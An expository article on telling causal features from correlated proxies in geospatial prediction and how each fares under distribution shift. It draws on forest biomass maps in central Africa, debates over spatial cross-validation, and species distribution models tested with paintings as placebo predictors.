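# Causal signals and correlated proxies in geospatial prediction, and how they fare under distribution shift

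## What separates a causal feature from a proxy

Geospatial prediction estimates a quantity at places where nobody has measured it, using other data about those places. The quantity may be the weight of wood in a forest, the income of a village or the number of burglaries on a street, and the data may be satellite images, maps, search logs or government records. A statistical model learns how the data relate to the quantity at places with measurements, then estimates the quantity at places without them. Statisticians call the quantity the outcome, Y, and the data the features or inputs, X.

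A causal feature is an input that would change the outcome if someone changed the input, whereas a proxy predicts the outcome without causing it. For example, a road affects a village's income by changing what the village can sell, while people buy lamps with the income they already have. A model can predict income from either the road or the light the lamps give off at night, but only the road would raise income.

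Anyone who wants to act on a map needs to know which features are causal and which are proxies. Someone who only wants to read the map can ignore the distinction until the model is used outside the setting it was trained in. The number of lamps that goes with a given income, for example, depends on the grid, the price of electricity and local habit, all of which change at a border or over a decade. According to an old and well-developed theory, links from cause to effect survive such changes better than other links do. The mathematics is sound, but it is much less clear whether the theory's assumptions hold for satellite images and administrative records.

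### Prediction and intervention

Prediction means estimating Y for a place where X has been observed, while intervention means setting X to some value and seeing what happens to Y. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with storks. The frequency of storks correlates with the human birth rate, so a model with stork frequency among its inputs might predict births well. But a politician could not use that model to find out whether increasing the number of storks would raise the birth rate.

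Researchers usually test a model by setting some measured places aside, training on the others and comparing the model's predictions with the measurements at the places set aside. If those places are chosen at random (random cross-validation), they come from the same distribution as the training data, and the error depends on that distribution alone. Different causal relationships can produce the same distribution. For example, X and Y might both be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. X may cause Y, so that Y = 0.8X plus noise of variance 0.36, or Y may cause X, so that X = 0.8Y plus noise of variance 0.36. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so more test data from the same places would not distinguish them. The best prediction of Y is also the same, 0.8X, with a squared error of 0.36. But if someone intervenes to raise X by one unit,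 Y rises by 0.8 if X is the cause and does not change if Y is the cause.

Geospatial papers mostly report accuracy as R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of Y. Here it is 0.64 under both accounts. A perfect model has an R² of 1, a model that does only as well as guessing the mean has 0, and a worse model has a negative R².

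The linear case with Gaussian noise is special. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that if the effect is a fixed function of the cause plus independent noise, then, with a few exceptions like this one, the data fit that form in at most one direction, so the shape of their distribution can reveal which variable is the cause. This requires an assumption about the noise and an analysis of the residuals, because test error can be low in either direction.

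### How proxies arise on a map

A feature can be a proxy because it shares a cause with the outcome. Rain helps maize grow and turns roadside grass green, so green roadside grass predicts a good harvest, but watering that grass would not help the maize.

Shared location is the source of correlation most specific to maps. If a country's soils get redder towards the east and its incomes fall towards the east, soil colour predicts income, even if the two gradients have entirely separate causes. Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values, makes such coincidences common. *An Instrumental Variables Framework to Unite Spatial Confounding Methods* (2024) describes it as a correlation that is high between close neighbours and decays with distance. Statisticians commonly measure it with an index called Moran's I, which the review *Spatial Confounding* (Pim, Prates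 and Carvalho, 2026) explains. A thousand villages along two smooth gradients therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observations would.

A proxy can also be an effect of the outcome, which makes it an anti-causal feature. Richer towns light more lamps, so brightness at night predicts wealth. Predicting a cause from its effect is common in machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image from which a program predicts the 7. Much remote sensing works the same way, since the light that reaches the satellite is an effect of what is on the ground.

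Recording practices can also make a feature predictive without making it causal. A district with a laboratory confirms more of its malaria cases, so the laboratory predicts recorded malaria although it doesn't cause the disease. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, note that a laboratory value may be a proxy for a patient's hidden condition, or a survey answer for local circumstances, and that a change in how people measure or report can weaken these relationships.

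### What changes when the data change

A domain is a setting with its own data distribution. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples that fit maps well. In the first, ten countries are each a domain, and the world's other countries are unseen domains. In the second, the domains are successive blocks of time, and the future is unseen. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data people use it on.

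Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. A crop model trained on flat districts and applied to hilly ones faces covariate shift, provided slope affects maize the same way in both. This can still reduce accuracy, because a model trained on limited data tends to fit well where the training inputs were dense and less well elsewhere, and the new inputs may fall where they were sparse. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same slope or brightness now goes with a different yield or income.

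Anti-causal features are prone to concept shift even when no mechanism has changed. Suppose that in two regions, brightness equals wealth plus unrelated noise of variance 1, with brightness and wealth measured from their means. If wealth has variance 1 in the first region, the best prediction of wealth there is half the brightness. If wealth has variance 4 in the second, the best prediction is four fifths of the brightness. Wealth affects brightness in the same way in both regions, but the best prediction differs because the variance of wealth differs.

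People who know about a model can also cause the shift themselves. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer who prices policies by a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. A driver can lower the quote by changing either one, but only adding safety features also lowers the true risk.

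### The case for causal features

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) minimises the average error on the pooled training data, so the model uses whatever features help predict the outcome Y there, whether they are causes or proxies. Bühlmann traces the argument for keeping only the causes to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. If a fixed rule produces Y from its direct causes and some independent noise, and the differences between domains neither act directly on Y nor change that rule, then Y given its direct causes has the same distribution in every domain, however else the domains differ. This property is called invariance, and proxies generally lack it.

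Invariance guarantees that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the inputs may be arbitrarily strong. In the linear case, Y = βC + ε, where C is the cause and ε is noise with mean zero. A modeller chooses a predictor bC + wS, which may also use a proxy S. In a new domain where interventions set C to c and S to s, the expected squared error is [(β − b)c − ws]² plus the variance of ε. Unless b = β and w = 0, some choice of c and s makes the bracketed term arbitrarily large. With b = β and w = 0, that term is zero, and the expected squared error is the variance of ε in every domain.

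Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a general form of the result, showing that across all domains where the invariance still holds, no predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error than the one that uses the invariant inputs. For linear models and unlimited interventions on everything except Y, *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits Meinshausen with the stronger result that the causal predictor is the only one with this property. The causal predictor's constant error, however, depends on noise that simply adds to the effect of the causes. If the noise enters in another way, as Kühne and colleagues note, the error can vary between domains, though only through covariate shift.

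### What the argument assumes

The guarantee requires that the inputs include every direct cause of Y, which spatial data rarely do. Wealth depends on soil, ports, past wars, remittances and much else that satellites don't record. If an unmeasured cause is distributed differently in the new region, Y given the measured causes changes too, even though the rule that produces Y stays the same. A proxy can then help. Zuo and Wang use an example in which the outcome is the sum of a measured cause, an unmeasured cause and noise, and the proxy reflects both causes plus its own noise. Each cause and noise term has a variance of 1. A predictor trained on undisturbed data has a squared error of 2 if it uses only the measured cause and 1.5 if it also uses the proxy. If the average of the unmeasured cause shifts by 2, the arithmetic of their example gives errors of 6 and 2.5, because the proxy captures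 half of a change that the causal predictor misses. If the unmeasured cause doesn't shift but the proxy gains extra noise, using the proxy gives a larger error than using the measured cause alone once the variance of that extra noise exceeds 2.

An unmeasured cause also distorts the estimated effect of a measured one when the two are correlated. Spatial statisticians call this spatial confounding, at least under the definition that Gilbert, Datta and colleagues (2021) recommend in *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding*. Under that definition, an unmeasured variable with a spatial pattern affects both the input and the outcome. Suppose engineers built roads where the soil was good. A regression of wealth on road access then attributes part of the soil's effect to the roads, and its estimate is wrong for a region where the roads follow an old railway instead. Road access is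 a real cause of wealth in this example, but it is also partly a proxy for soil quality. The error can be large enough to change the sign of an estimate. Pim and colleagues cite studies of house prices and retail sales in which correcting for spatial dependence reversed results that had made no economic sense.

A common remedy for missing variables is to add each place's coordinates as a stand-in. Gilbert and colleagues show that this removes the bias only if the missing variable is a nearly continuous function of location. Household income is not, because it differs between neighbours. Adding coordinates also ties the model to the region it was trained on, because a curve fitted to one country's latitudes and longitudes has no meaning in another.

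Data sets can also differ in which causes they record. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, describe a model moved from a hospital with data on lifestyle and blood tests to a laboratory with data on blood tests and genomes. They prove that agreement on the shared variable does not determine the right predictor for the laboratory. Two national censuses with different questionnaires pose the same problem.

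The guarantee also requires the mechanism to be the same everywhere. That is plausible for physics and some biology, but much less so for economics. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but done much less in California, and they consider such variation typical. Similarly, a road to a port and a road to a closed frontier look the same on a map but can have different economic effects. A complete list of causes, including unmeasured ones such as the port, would restore the invariance in principle, but that is little help to someone who has only the map.

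Whatever distinguishes the domains must also not affect the outcome directly. A regional subsidy paid to every household violates this condition because it raises wealth at every level of road access. A subtler problem is interference, where a change in one place affects the outcome in another. If a new road draws traders away from the next valley, road access no longer has a single, well-defined effect on wealth in each village.

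Finally, the worst case is less relevant when it allows interventions stronger than the differences between real regions, which are limited. Nastl and Hardt's benchmark results went against causal feature sets and against invariant risk minimisation (a training method that looks for stable signals). In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong.

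Researchers can partly test invariance across the domains they already have, for example with invariant causal prediction, but they cannot test it in a domain where they have no outcomes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that invariance in the new domain is a strong assumption, but they doubt that anyone can say anything useful about unseen domains without an assumption of that type.

### Roads and lamps, with numbers

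A small example compares a causal feature of wealth, road access, with an anti-causal one, brightness at night. Let C be a village's road access and U everything else that affects its wealth, independent of C, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Wealth is Y = C + U. Brightness is S = aY + V, where a is the strength of wealth's effect on brightness and V is noise of variance 0.5 from cloud, street lighting and the sensor. In the training region, a = 1.

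A model that uses only road access predicts wealth as C and misses U, so its squared error is 1. Wealth has variance 2, so the model's R² is 0.5. Adding brightness helps because it contains U. S − C equals U + V, and U accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of that variance. The best linear estimate of U is therefore (2/3)(S − C), and adding C gives the best linear predictor of wealth, C/3 + 2S/3. Its squared error is 1/3 and its R² is 0.83. Ordinary training will produce this predictor, which is much more accurate than the causal one on held-out villages from the same region.

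Now take it, unchanged, to a region with another value of a. The prediction error is (2/3)(1 − a)C + (1 − 2a/3)U − (2/3)V, and its mean square is

(4/9)(1 − a)² + (1 − 2a/3)² + 2/9.

The second-to-last column of the table gives the error of a model refitted to C and S using data from the new region.

| a in the new region | Error of C/3 + 2S/3 | Its R² | Error after refitting | Error of C alone |
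|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1 |

If wealth produces only half as much light as before (a = 0.5), the old predictor, which uses brightness as a proxy, still has a lower error than road access alone, 0.78 against 1. This advantage disappears at about a = 0.35. At a = 0 brightness is pure noise, and the old predictor does worse because it gives that noise a weight of two thirds and gives road access only a third of the weight it should have.

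The refitted errors show that lost information is only part of the problem. At a = 0.35, brightness is still useful to a model with the right weights, but the old weights make poor use of it. At a = 3, brightness is an almost perfect measure of wealth, and the refitted model's error is 0.05. The transferred predictor still does worse than the mean there, because it greatly overestimates the wealth of every bright village. There is therefore also an upper break-even point, at about a = 2.15, above which the transferred predictor does worse than the mean.

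The predictor that uses C alone keeps an error of 1 throughout the table because the example assumes that the mechanism and the distribution of U stay fixed. If a stays at 1 but unmeasured causes make the new region richer by 2 on average, the error of C alone jumps to 5, while the error of the predictor that includes brightness rises only to 0.78.

Which predictor has the lower error thus depends on the size of the shift and on where it occurs. Someone who plans to use the model in many regions can compare average errors instead of worst-case errors. If a varies between regions with mean 1 and standard deviation τ, the average error of the predictor with brightness is (3 + 8τ²)/9, which exceeds 1 when τ is above about 0.87. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed the same structure with several training domains. They showed that when the coefficient corresponding to a has mean zero across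 domains, the causal predictor is never worse on average than one trained on the pooled data. For any other mean, their proof requires the coefficient's spread to be large enough.

*Causality and Generalizability* (2021) places ordinary least squares and the causal coefficient at the two ends of a spectrum of estimators, each optimal for its own class of shifts. Those in between guard against interventions up to a strength that the modeller picks. Kühne and colleagues show that a model can safely keep an effect of the outcome if no intervention can act directly on that effect or on any variable between the outcome and it. Brightness would qualify if a were the same everywhere. Training data from a single region can't be used to check whether a is the same in the next country, because that depends on electricity and lamps there.

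## Forest biomass maps in central Africa

Estimates of how much carbon tropical forests store, and how much clearing them releases, depend on maps of aboveground biomass, the weight of living vegetation above the soil. Foresters can measure biomass only on small plots, so models estimate it elsewhere. Two maps of the whole tropics became standard references, both with good reported accuracy. But they show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, which has the world's second-largest block of tropical forest.

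In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed the way researchers had tested the models. The usual test, random cross-validation, ignores spatial autocorrelation, so a model can pass it without learning any relationship that holds away from the sampled places. To show this, they built a typical biomass model and tested it in several ways.

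### The data and the model

Ploton and colleagues used ground data from 113 logging concessions in five countries, where foresters had measured 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots. Averaging the plots gave biomass estimates for about 60,000 pixels, each 1 km across. The researchers dropped pixels with gaps in the forest, fewer than three plots, or signs of clearing or fire, which left 28,225 for the model. Biomass averaged 296 megagrams, or tonnes, per hectare (Mg/ha).

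The model had 36 inputs. Nine described the light that the forest reflects, recorded by the satellite sensor MODIS between 2000 and 2010. Another 22 described the climate, four the terrain and one the soil. Reflected light is an anti-causal feature, since the forest produces it, while rainfall and soil are plausible causes of biomass. None of these inputs looked very promising, because MODIS readings stop carrying information about biomass above roughly 100 Mg/ha, far below the average in these forests, and earlier work had found that the environment's influence on biomass is weak or varies greatly from place to place.

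Ploton and colleagues used a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training pixels into small groups by a series of thresholds, such as rainfall above 1,700 mm and slope below 5 degrees. For a new pixel, the tree predicts the mean biomass of the group it falls into. Because the trees can split on 36 inputs, the groups can be very specific.

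Random ten-fold cross-validation divides the data at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. It gave an R² of 0.53 and a root mean squared error of 56.5 Mg/ha, or 19% of the average biomass. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so it can't be negative. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that satellite and climate data account for half the variation in forest biomass.

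### Testing farther from the training data

Biomass in the region is autocorrelated over distances of up to about 120 km, and the inventory pixels lie in dense clusters, so almost any randomly chosen test pixel has training pixels close by. If the biomass of neighbouring pixels had a correlation of 0.73, predicting a pixel's biomass from one neighbour alone could give an R² of 0.73², or about 0.53.

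Spatial cross-validation removes this help. Ploton and colleagues grouped the pixels into 44 geographical clusters, none more than 150 km across, and predicted each cluster from the others. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 Mg/ha. Predicting the mean of the training pixels everywhere gave an error of 82 Mg/ha, so the random forest, with its 36 inputs, reduced the squared error by only 11%.

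Pixels at the edge of a cluster can still have close neighbours in the next one, so Ploton and colleagues also directly controlled the distance between training and test pixels. They picked a test pixel, removed every training pixel within a given radius, trained the model on the rest and predicted the test pixel's biomass. They did this for 1,000 test pixels at each of 16 radii from 0 to 150 km. R² averaged 0.50 at a radius of 0, and fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km.

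A buffer can also make the test unfair by removing all the training data for one kind of terrain. If all the mountain pixels lie within 100 km of each other, a 100 km buffer around one of them removes the rest, and a poor prediction for that pixel is then weak evidence of how the model performs on familiar terrain. Ploton and colleagues therefore discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the training data left after the largest buffer. A pixel could still combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way, but the check makes it hard to attribute the whole collapse to unfamiliar inputs.

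### A model that had only coordinates

The decisive comparison was with a random forest whose only inputs were each pixel's geographic coordinates, which do not themselves affect tree growth. This model did about as well as the one with 36 environmental and satellite inputs, in both R² and error, at every buffer distance.

Ploton and colleagues also trained a model to predict each pixel's coordinates from the 36 inputs. With only 500 training pixels, it located the others with an error of about 25 km, well within the 120 km over which biomass is autocorrelated. The inputs together therefore indicate where a pixel is. A particular mix of rainfall, temperature, elevation and reflected light occurs in one neighbourhood, the training pixels there have similar biomass, and the random forest predicts their average.

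Equal accuracy alone doesn't show that rainfall was standing in for location. Coordinates could instead have been standing in for rainfall, if rainfall determined biomass and varied smoothly across the map. But then the model with rainfall among its inputs should have kept some of its accuracy at 100 km, where coordinates no longer help, and it didn't. This result doesn't rule out another possibility, that rainfall might affect biomass differently in each district because of differences in soil, species or history that the inputs don't capture. The local relationships would then be causal, but a model trained elsewhere would still fail, so the two explanations have the same consequence for mapping an unsampled district.

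Rainfall is thus a plausible cause of biomass, but this model probably used it as a proxy for location. A feature can be causal in the world even if a model uses it for another reason, and we can't determine either from a list of inputs. Rankings of which inputs matter most don't help much either, because an input can rank high just because it indicates location.

The problem also appears in a global map of soil nematodes, which was made with 73 inputs and had an R² of 0.86 in random cross-validation. Ploton and colleagues got an R² of 0.8 from the same data with coordinates alone.

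Ploton and colleagues acknowledged that their MODIS inputs were ten-year summaries that left out seasonal changes, and that another treatment of the satellite data might do better. They claimed only that the two reference maps would be no better than plain interpolation between the measurements behind them, not that the maps were wrong. Those measurements came from a satellite laser that sampled the ground every 170 m along tracks tens of kilometres apart. Random test points on such tracks would have very near neighbours too, but the researchers could not check because the data were not public.

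### Why checks on residuals missed the problem

Statisticians routinely look for spatial patterns in a model's residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. If the model underestimates biomass throughout one valley and overestimates it throughout the next, it probably lacks a variable that differs between the valleys. Statisticians usually check for such patterns with a variogram, which plots how much the residuals at two places differ, on average, against the distance between the places. The plot is flat if the residuals have no spatial pattern.

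The residuals showed no spatial pattern here, even for the held-out pixels in random cross-validation. The random forest had used its inputs to reproduce the spatial pattern of biomass around the training pixels, and the held-out pixels lay within the same pattern, so only noise remained. A model with the right causes would be expected to leave residuals like these, but so would a model that had learned a map of the sampled area. The check can therefore reveal a pattern that the model has missed, but not whether the model would find the pattern again somewhere else.

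### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected strongly in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that a map has a definite accuracy, which is its error averaged over all its pixels, and that the way to estimate it is to measure biomass at a probability sample of locations, where every pixel has a known, positive chance of selection. With simple random sampling, the sample's mean squared error is an unbiased estimate of the map's.

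Spatial autocorrelation doesn't invalidate this estimate, because the estimate's randomness comes from which locations are drawn, not from the forest. Some test pixels will fall beside training pixels, but only as often as pixels across the whole map do. If the model predicts those pixels well because it has memorised the neighbourhood, the map is still accurate there.

They tested the argument on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated one of the two reference maps that Ploton and colleagues had criticised as the true biomass, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training pixels, fitted a random forest with 28 inputs, estimated its error by several methods, and compared each estimate with the real error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

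Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training pixels formed a regular grid or a simple random sample, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Spatial cross-validation was too pessimistic under all three designs, and severely so when it used buffers, which were 350 km wide. A separate random sample of 500 test pixels gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Treating a modelled map as the truth is reasonable for comparing validation methods, as Wadoux and colleagues say, but the experiment can't show how well satellites measure real trees.

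The central African plots are clustered in logging concessions, with large unsampled areas between them. Judging by the Amazon results, an R² of 0.53 is too high for a map of the whole region, and 0.14 is probably too low because many pixels lie near a concession. Ploton and colleagues mapped the expected R² as a function of distance to the nearest inventory pixel, which is more useful than either number.

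Wadoux and colleagues also objected that Ploton and colleagues had neither measured how strongly biomass depends on the inputs nor tried to explain its causes, and that nobody had defined what it means to validate a model as opposed to a map. Error figures alone leave those questions open, but the comparison with coordinates gives direct evidence about what the inputs contribute. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) offer a workable definition in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*. Validating a model means estimating how well it predicts new data when no representative test sample exists, for instance in a region without measurements. They simulated 100 landscapes and fitted random forests that lacked some of the true inputs and included four irrelevant ones. Spatial cross-validation generally estimated performance better than random cross-validation, and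 it worked best when the held-out points formed contiguous groups with a buffer around them.

Both sides can therefore be right about their own question. A probability sample is the best way to find the average error of a finished map. Wherever training plots were dense, it would correctly show a low average error for the coordinates-only model. But the sample covers only the area and period it was drawn from, so it can't be used to judge whether the model would work in the next country. Linnenbrink (2024) also points out that such a sample often can't be collected, because access is limited or the fieldwork is too expensive.

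### Matching the test to the map

Most mapmakers have clustered data and no probability sample. Suppose their plots lie 2 km apart in a few districts, while half the pixels on the map are more than 40 km from any plot. Random cross-validation is too easy a test here because it checks predictions about 2 km from the nearest training plot, while a buffer of 150 km around every test point makes the test too hard.

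Nearest-neighbour distance matching chooses test sets meant to be about as hard to predict as the map. It compares the distances from map pixels to their nearest training points with the distances from held-out points to the nearest points still in training. A good split gives these two sets of distances similar distributions. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between the two sets when both are sorted from smallest to largest. If the training points cover the map evenly, the method produces something close to random cross-validation. If much of the map is far from any training point, it holds out whole groups of neighbouring points, much as spatial cross-validation does.

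Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the Amazon experiment with this method included. They kept the 28 inputs and the random forest and used four sampling designs: training points placed randomly across the whole area, points that missed some parts of it, clustered points, and points that all lay outside the region to be mapped. They repeated each design 100 times and compared every estimate of the root mean squared error with the true error over the prediction area.

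The distance-matched estimates were reliable under the first three designs. Random cross-validation was suitable for the random sample but tended to be too optimistic for the other designs, while spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the error when the training points were random or nearly so. When the model had to predict an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation, including distance matching, was too optimistic. Matching the distances more closely did not help enough, because the new region had conditions that no training point shared and that no split of the training data can reproduce.

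The choice of cross-validation method makes a large difference to the estimated accuracy of published maps. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a reassessment by Ludwig and others of two global maps. Switching from random to spatial cross-validation lowered R² from 0.46 to 0.19 for nematodes and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area, a plant trait.

Another approach is to leave the test sets unchanged and weight the errors. *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) tests weights based on sampling intensity, so that a test point in a crowded cluster counts for less than an isolated one. All four researchers who raised the 2021 objection worked on the paper. The sides have moved closer since 2021. They agree that a probability sample is best and that random cross-validation overstates the accuracy of a model trained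 on clustered data.

### The area of applicability

Even a well-estimated average error doesn't show which parts of a map to trust. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed marking off an area of applicability, the part of the map where the cross-validation error should hold on average. They find this area by comparing the inputs at each pixel with those in the training data.

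Calculating the dissimilarity index starts with scaling each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Each scaled input is then multiplied by its importance to the model, which Meyer and Pebesma measured as the increase in squared error after randomly shuffling that input's values. The index is the distance from the new pixel to the nearest training point, measured in these weighted inputs rather than in kilometres, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points. A value of 0 means that some training point has identical inputs, and a value above 1 means that the nearest training point is farther away than the average distance between training points.

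Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off from the training data. They calculate the same index for every training point, but measure the distance to the nearest point in the other cross-validation folds, which the model was trained on when it predicted that point. The area of applicability contains every pixel whose index is no higher than the 95th percentile of the training points' values.

They chose 95% after 972 simulations with artificial outcomes across Europe, in which the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one example, with 50 training points and an outcome between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. Mapmakers often report the spread of predictions among a random forest's trees as uncertainty, but this spread did not match the pattern of the true error.

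The cut-off depends on the folds, so each kind of cross-validation produces a different area. In an example with clustered training points, random cross-validation gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043. The estimate from random cross-validation is therefore roughly correct for places very similar to the training points, but too optimistic for the whole map.

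Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that some parts of the method are arbitrary. Taking the logarithm of an input leaves a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged but can move the boundary of the area considerably. One isolated training point also counts as much as a hundred similar ones, so Nowosad recommends mapping the local density of training points as well in *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a post on his blog Thinking in spatial patterns.

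Its main limitation for a model that relies on proxies is that the dissimilarity index uses the inputs at the new pixel but not the outcome there, so it can detect covariate shift but not concept shift. For example, two valleys could have the same rainfall, slopes and soil, even though loggers cleared one of them forty years ago and its regrown canopy has since closed. Because MODIS readings barely change above 100 Mg/ha, the two valleys can give nearly the same readings even if the regrown forest holds half as much wood. If the training data include the old forest, the index for a pixel in the regrown one is close to 0, well inside the area of applicability.

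The simulations could not have exposed this weakness, since a single formula produced the outcome from the climate inputs everywhere in Europe. There is some evidence of it in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues kept only test pixels whose inputs lay within the range of the remaining training data, a cruder test of familiarity than the dissimilarity index, and R² still fell to nearly zero beyond 100 km. Linnenbrink and colleagues note more generally that when a model lacks important inputs, a new region can have inputs similar to those in the training data but a different relationship between inputs and outcome.

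### Coordinates as extra inputs

Location predicts biomass well, and many mapmakers add coordinates as model inputs by default. Milà, Ludwig and colleagues examined when this helps in *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*. They simulated landscapes, took about 200 training points from one part of each and fitted 12,800 random forests. Some models used only environmental inputs, while others also used coordinates, distances to the corners and centre of the map, or distances to every training point. They then measured the error both in the sampled part and in a separate part with no training points.

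Within the sampled part, the location inputs improved predictions only when the training points were placed regularly or at random and the residuals of the model without location inputs were strongly autocorrelated, as happens when an important variable is missing. Every pixel then has training points near enough for location to serve as a proxy for the missing variable. In all other cases, the location inputs made no difference or made predictions worse.

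They worked poorly in the separate part because of how a random forest makes predictions. Its trees can split the training pixels by longitude only at values within the training region. Every pixel farther east falls on the same side of all those splits, so the model treats it as if it lay on the region's eastern edge. The biomass along that edge then influences the predictions for the whole of the next country.

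In real data from Spain, location inputs improved the map of air temperature, because weather stations are well spread across the country and temperature is strongly autocorrelated. The same inputs did not improve the map of fine particles in the air, for which the stations are clustered and the autocorrelation is weaker. A mapmaker who relied on random cross-validation could easily have missed this difference, because in the simulations it generally favoured models with location inputs even where they were unsuitable. Distance-matched validation and probability samples ranked the models correctly.

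## Species range models tested with paintings and on other continents

Ecologists map where a species can live much as foresters map biomass. They use the maps to choose nature reserves, predict where a weed could spread and estimate how ranges will move as the climate warms. They usually make the maps with species distribution models, which rely on associations between environmental variables and places where people have recorded the species, as Aiello-Lammens, Paz and colleagues explain in *A brief introduction to species distribution modeling for conservation educators and practitioners*.

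### From sightings to a suitability map

The modeller divides the study area into cells and gives each cell a value for every environmental layer, such as winter temperature, rainfall or elevation. Cells with a sighting count as presences. Collections of sightings seldom include searches that failed to find the species, so the model usually compares the presences with background cells drawn from the whole study area. It finds combinations of inputs that are more common among the presences than in the background, and scores every cell accordingly. If a plant's records come mainly from places with mild winters and wet summers, other places with that climate get high scores too, even if nobody has seen the plant there. The scores rank cells by suitability but don't give the probability that the plant is present, because a cell without records may be one that nobody has searched.

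Researchers most often judge these models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen presence record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Matching expert range maps with species distribution model predictions* quotes a rule of thumb that an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. The models for more than 98% of the species in that paper had an AUC above 0.9.

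One reason for such high scores is that AUC depends on the size of the study area. Suppose a model poorly separates presences from nearby empty cells, with an AUC of 0.65. The modeller then enlarges the area until three quarters of the empty cells lie in deserts or on glaciers, which the model always ranks below the presences. The AUC rises to 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.91, even though the model is no better at finding the plant where it could grow.

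*The Relative Impact of Climate Change on the Extinction Risk* shows the size of this effect for 13 Andean tree species. Three kinds of model had mean AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88 when the background cells came from the whole region, but between 0.60 and 0.70 when they came only from the area around each species' current range. Chefaoui (2008) found that, for a threatened Iberian moth, taking the presumed absences from environments less like the moth's own improved the accuracy scores but made the models overpredict its range more.

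### Paintings as predictors

Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, tested whether the usual scores can identify a model that makes no biological sense. They laid paintings over a map of Europe and its surroundings, so that each cell took its values from the part of the canvas that covered it. *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology* (Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the procedure and shows two of the paintings, a portrait by John Singer Sargent and a landscape by Zhang Daqian. Fourcade and colleagues compared 20 painted layers with 20 real layers of climate and terrain. They condensed each set with principal components analysis, which replaces correlated layers with uncorrelated combinations of them, and used both sets to model 509 European species.

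Most of the painting models counted as good, and some scored higher than models of the same species with real inputs. For the land snail *Candidula unifasciata*, for example, the paintings did better when the records were split at random. On average, the scores distinguished real from fake inputs better when the split tested whether a model could transfer to other areas. Fourcade and colleagues therefore recommended judging models only by how well they transfer to distant areas, and advised great caution even then.

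The colours in a painting have no effect on where snails live, but they form large patches, much as similar temperatures do on a climate map. A model can therefore use the colours to identify locations, as the forest model in central Africa probably used rainfall. Suppose ten layers each divide the map into light and dark halves, independently of one another. Each combination of light and dark then covers, on average, 1/1,024 of the map, so a combination that occurs in the snail's range is rare elsewhere. A flexible model can learn the few combinations in the range and give everywhere else a low score. Randomly chosen test records have the same combinations, so they also score highly.

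A range can be clustered even if the environment did not shape it. Yanco and colleagues simulated animals settling a landscape with two habitats. In some runs the animals preferred one habitat, while in others they ignored habitat and settled near animals that were already there. In the second case, where the first animal happened to land strongly influenced where the rest settled. The share of animals in each habitat was often not enough to distinguish a strong attraction to neighbours from a preference for the habitat.

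### What a placebo predictor shows

A painting used in this way is a placebo predictor, an input that cannot affect the outcome but has a spatial pattern broadly like that of a real input. If placebo predictors score 0.85, the same score from climate layers is not evidence for or against an effect of climate. Even if frost sets the snail's northern limit exactly, a frost map and a painting would both pass a test in which every test record has a training record nearby.

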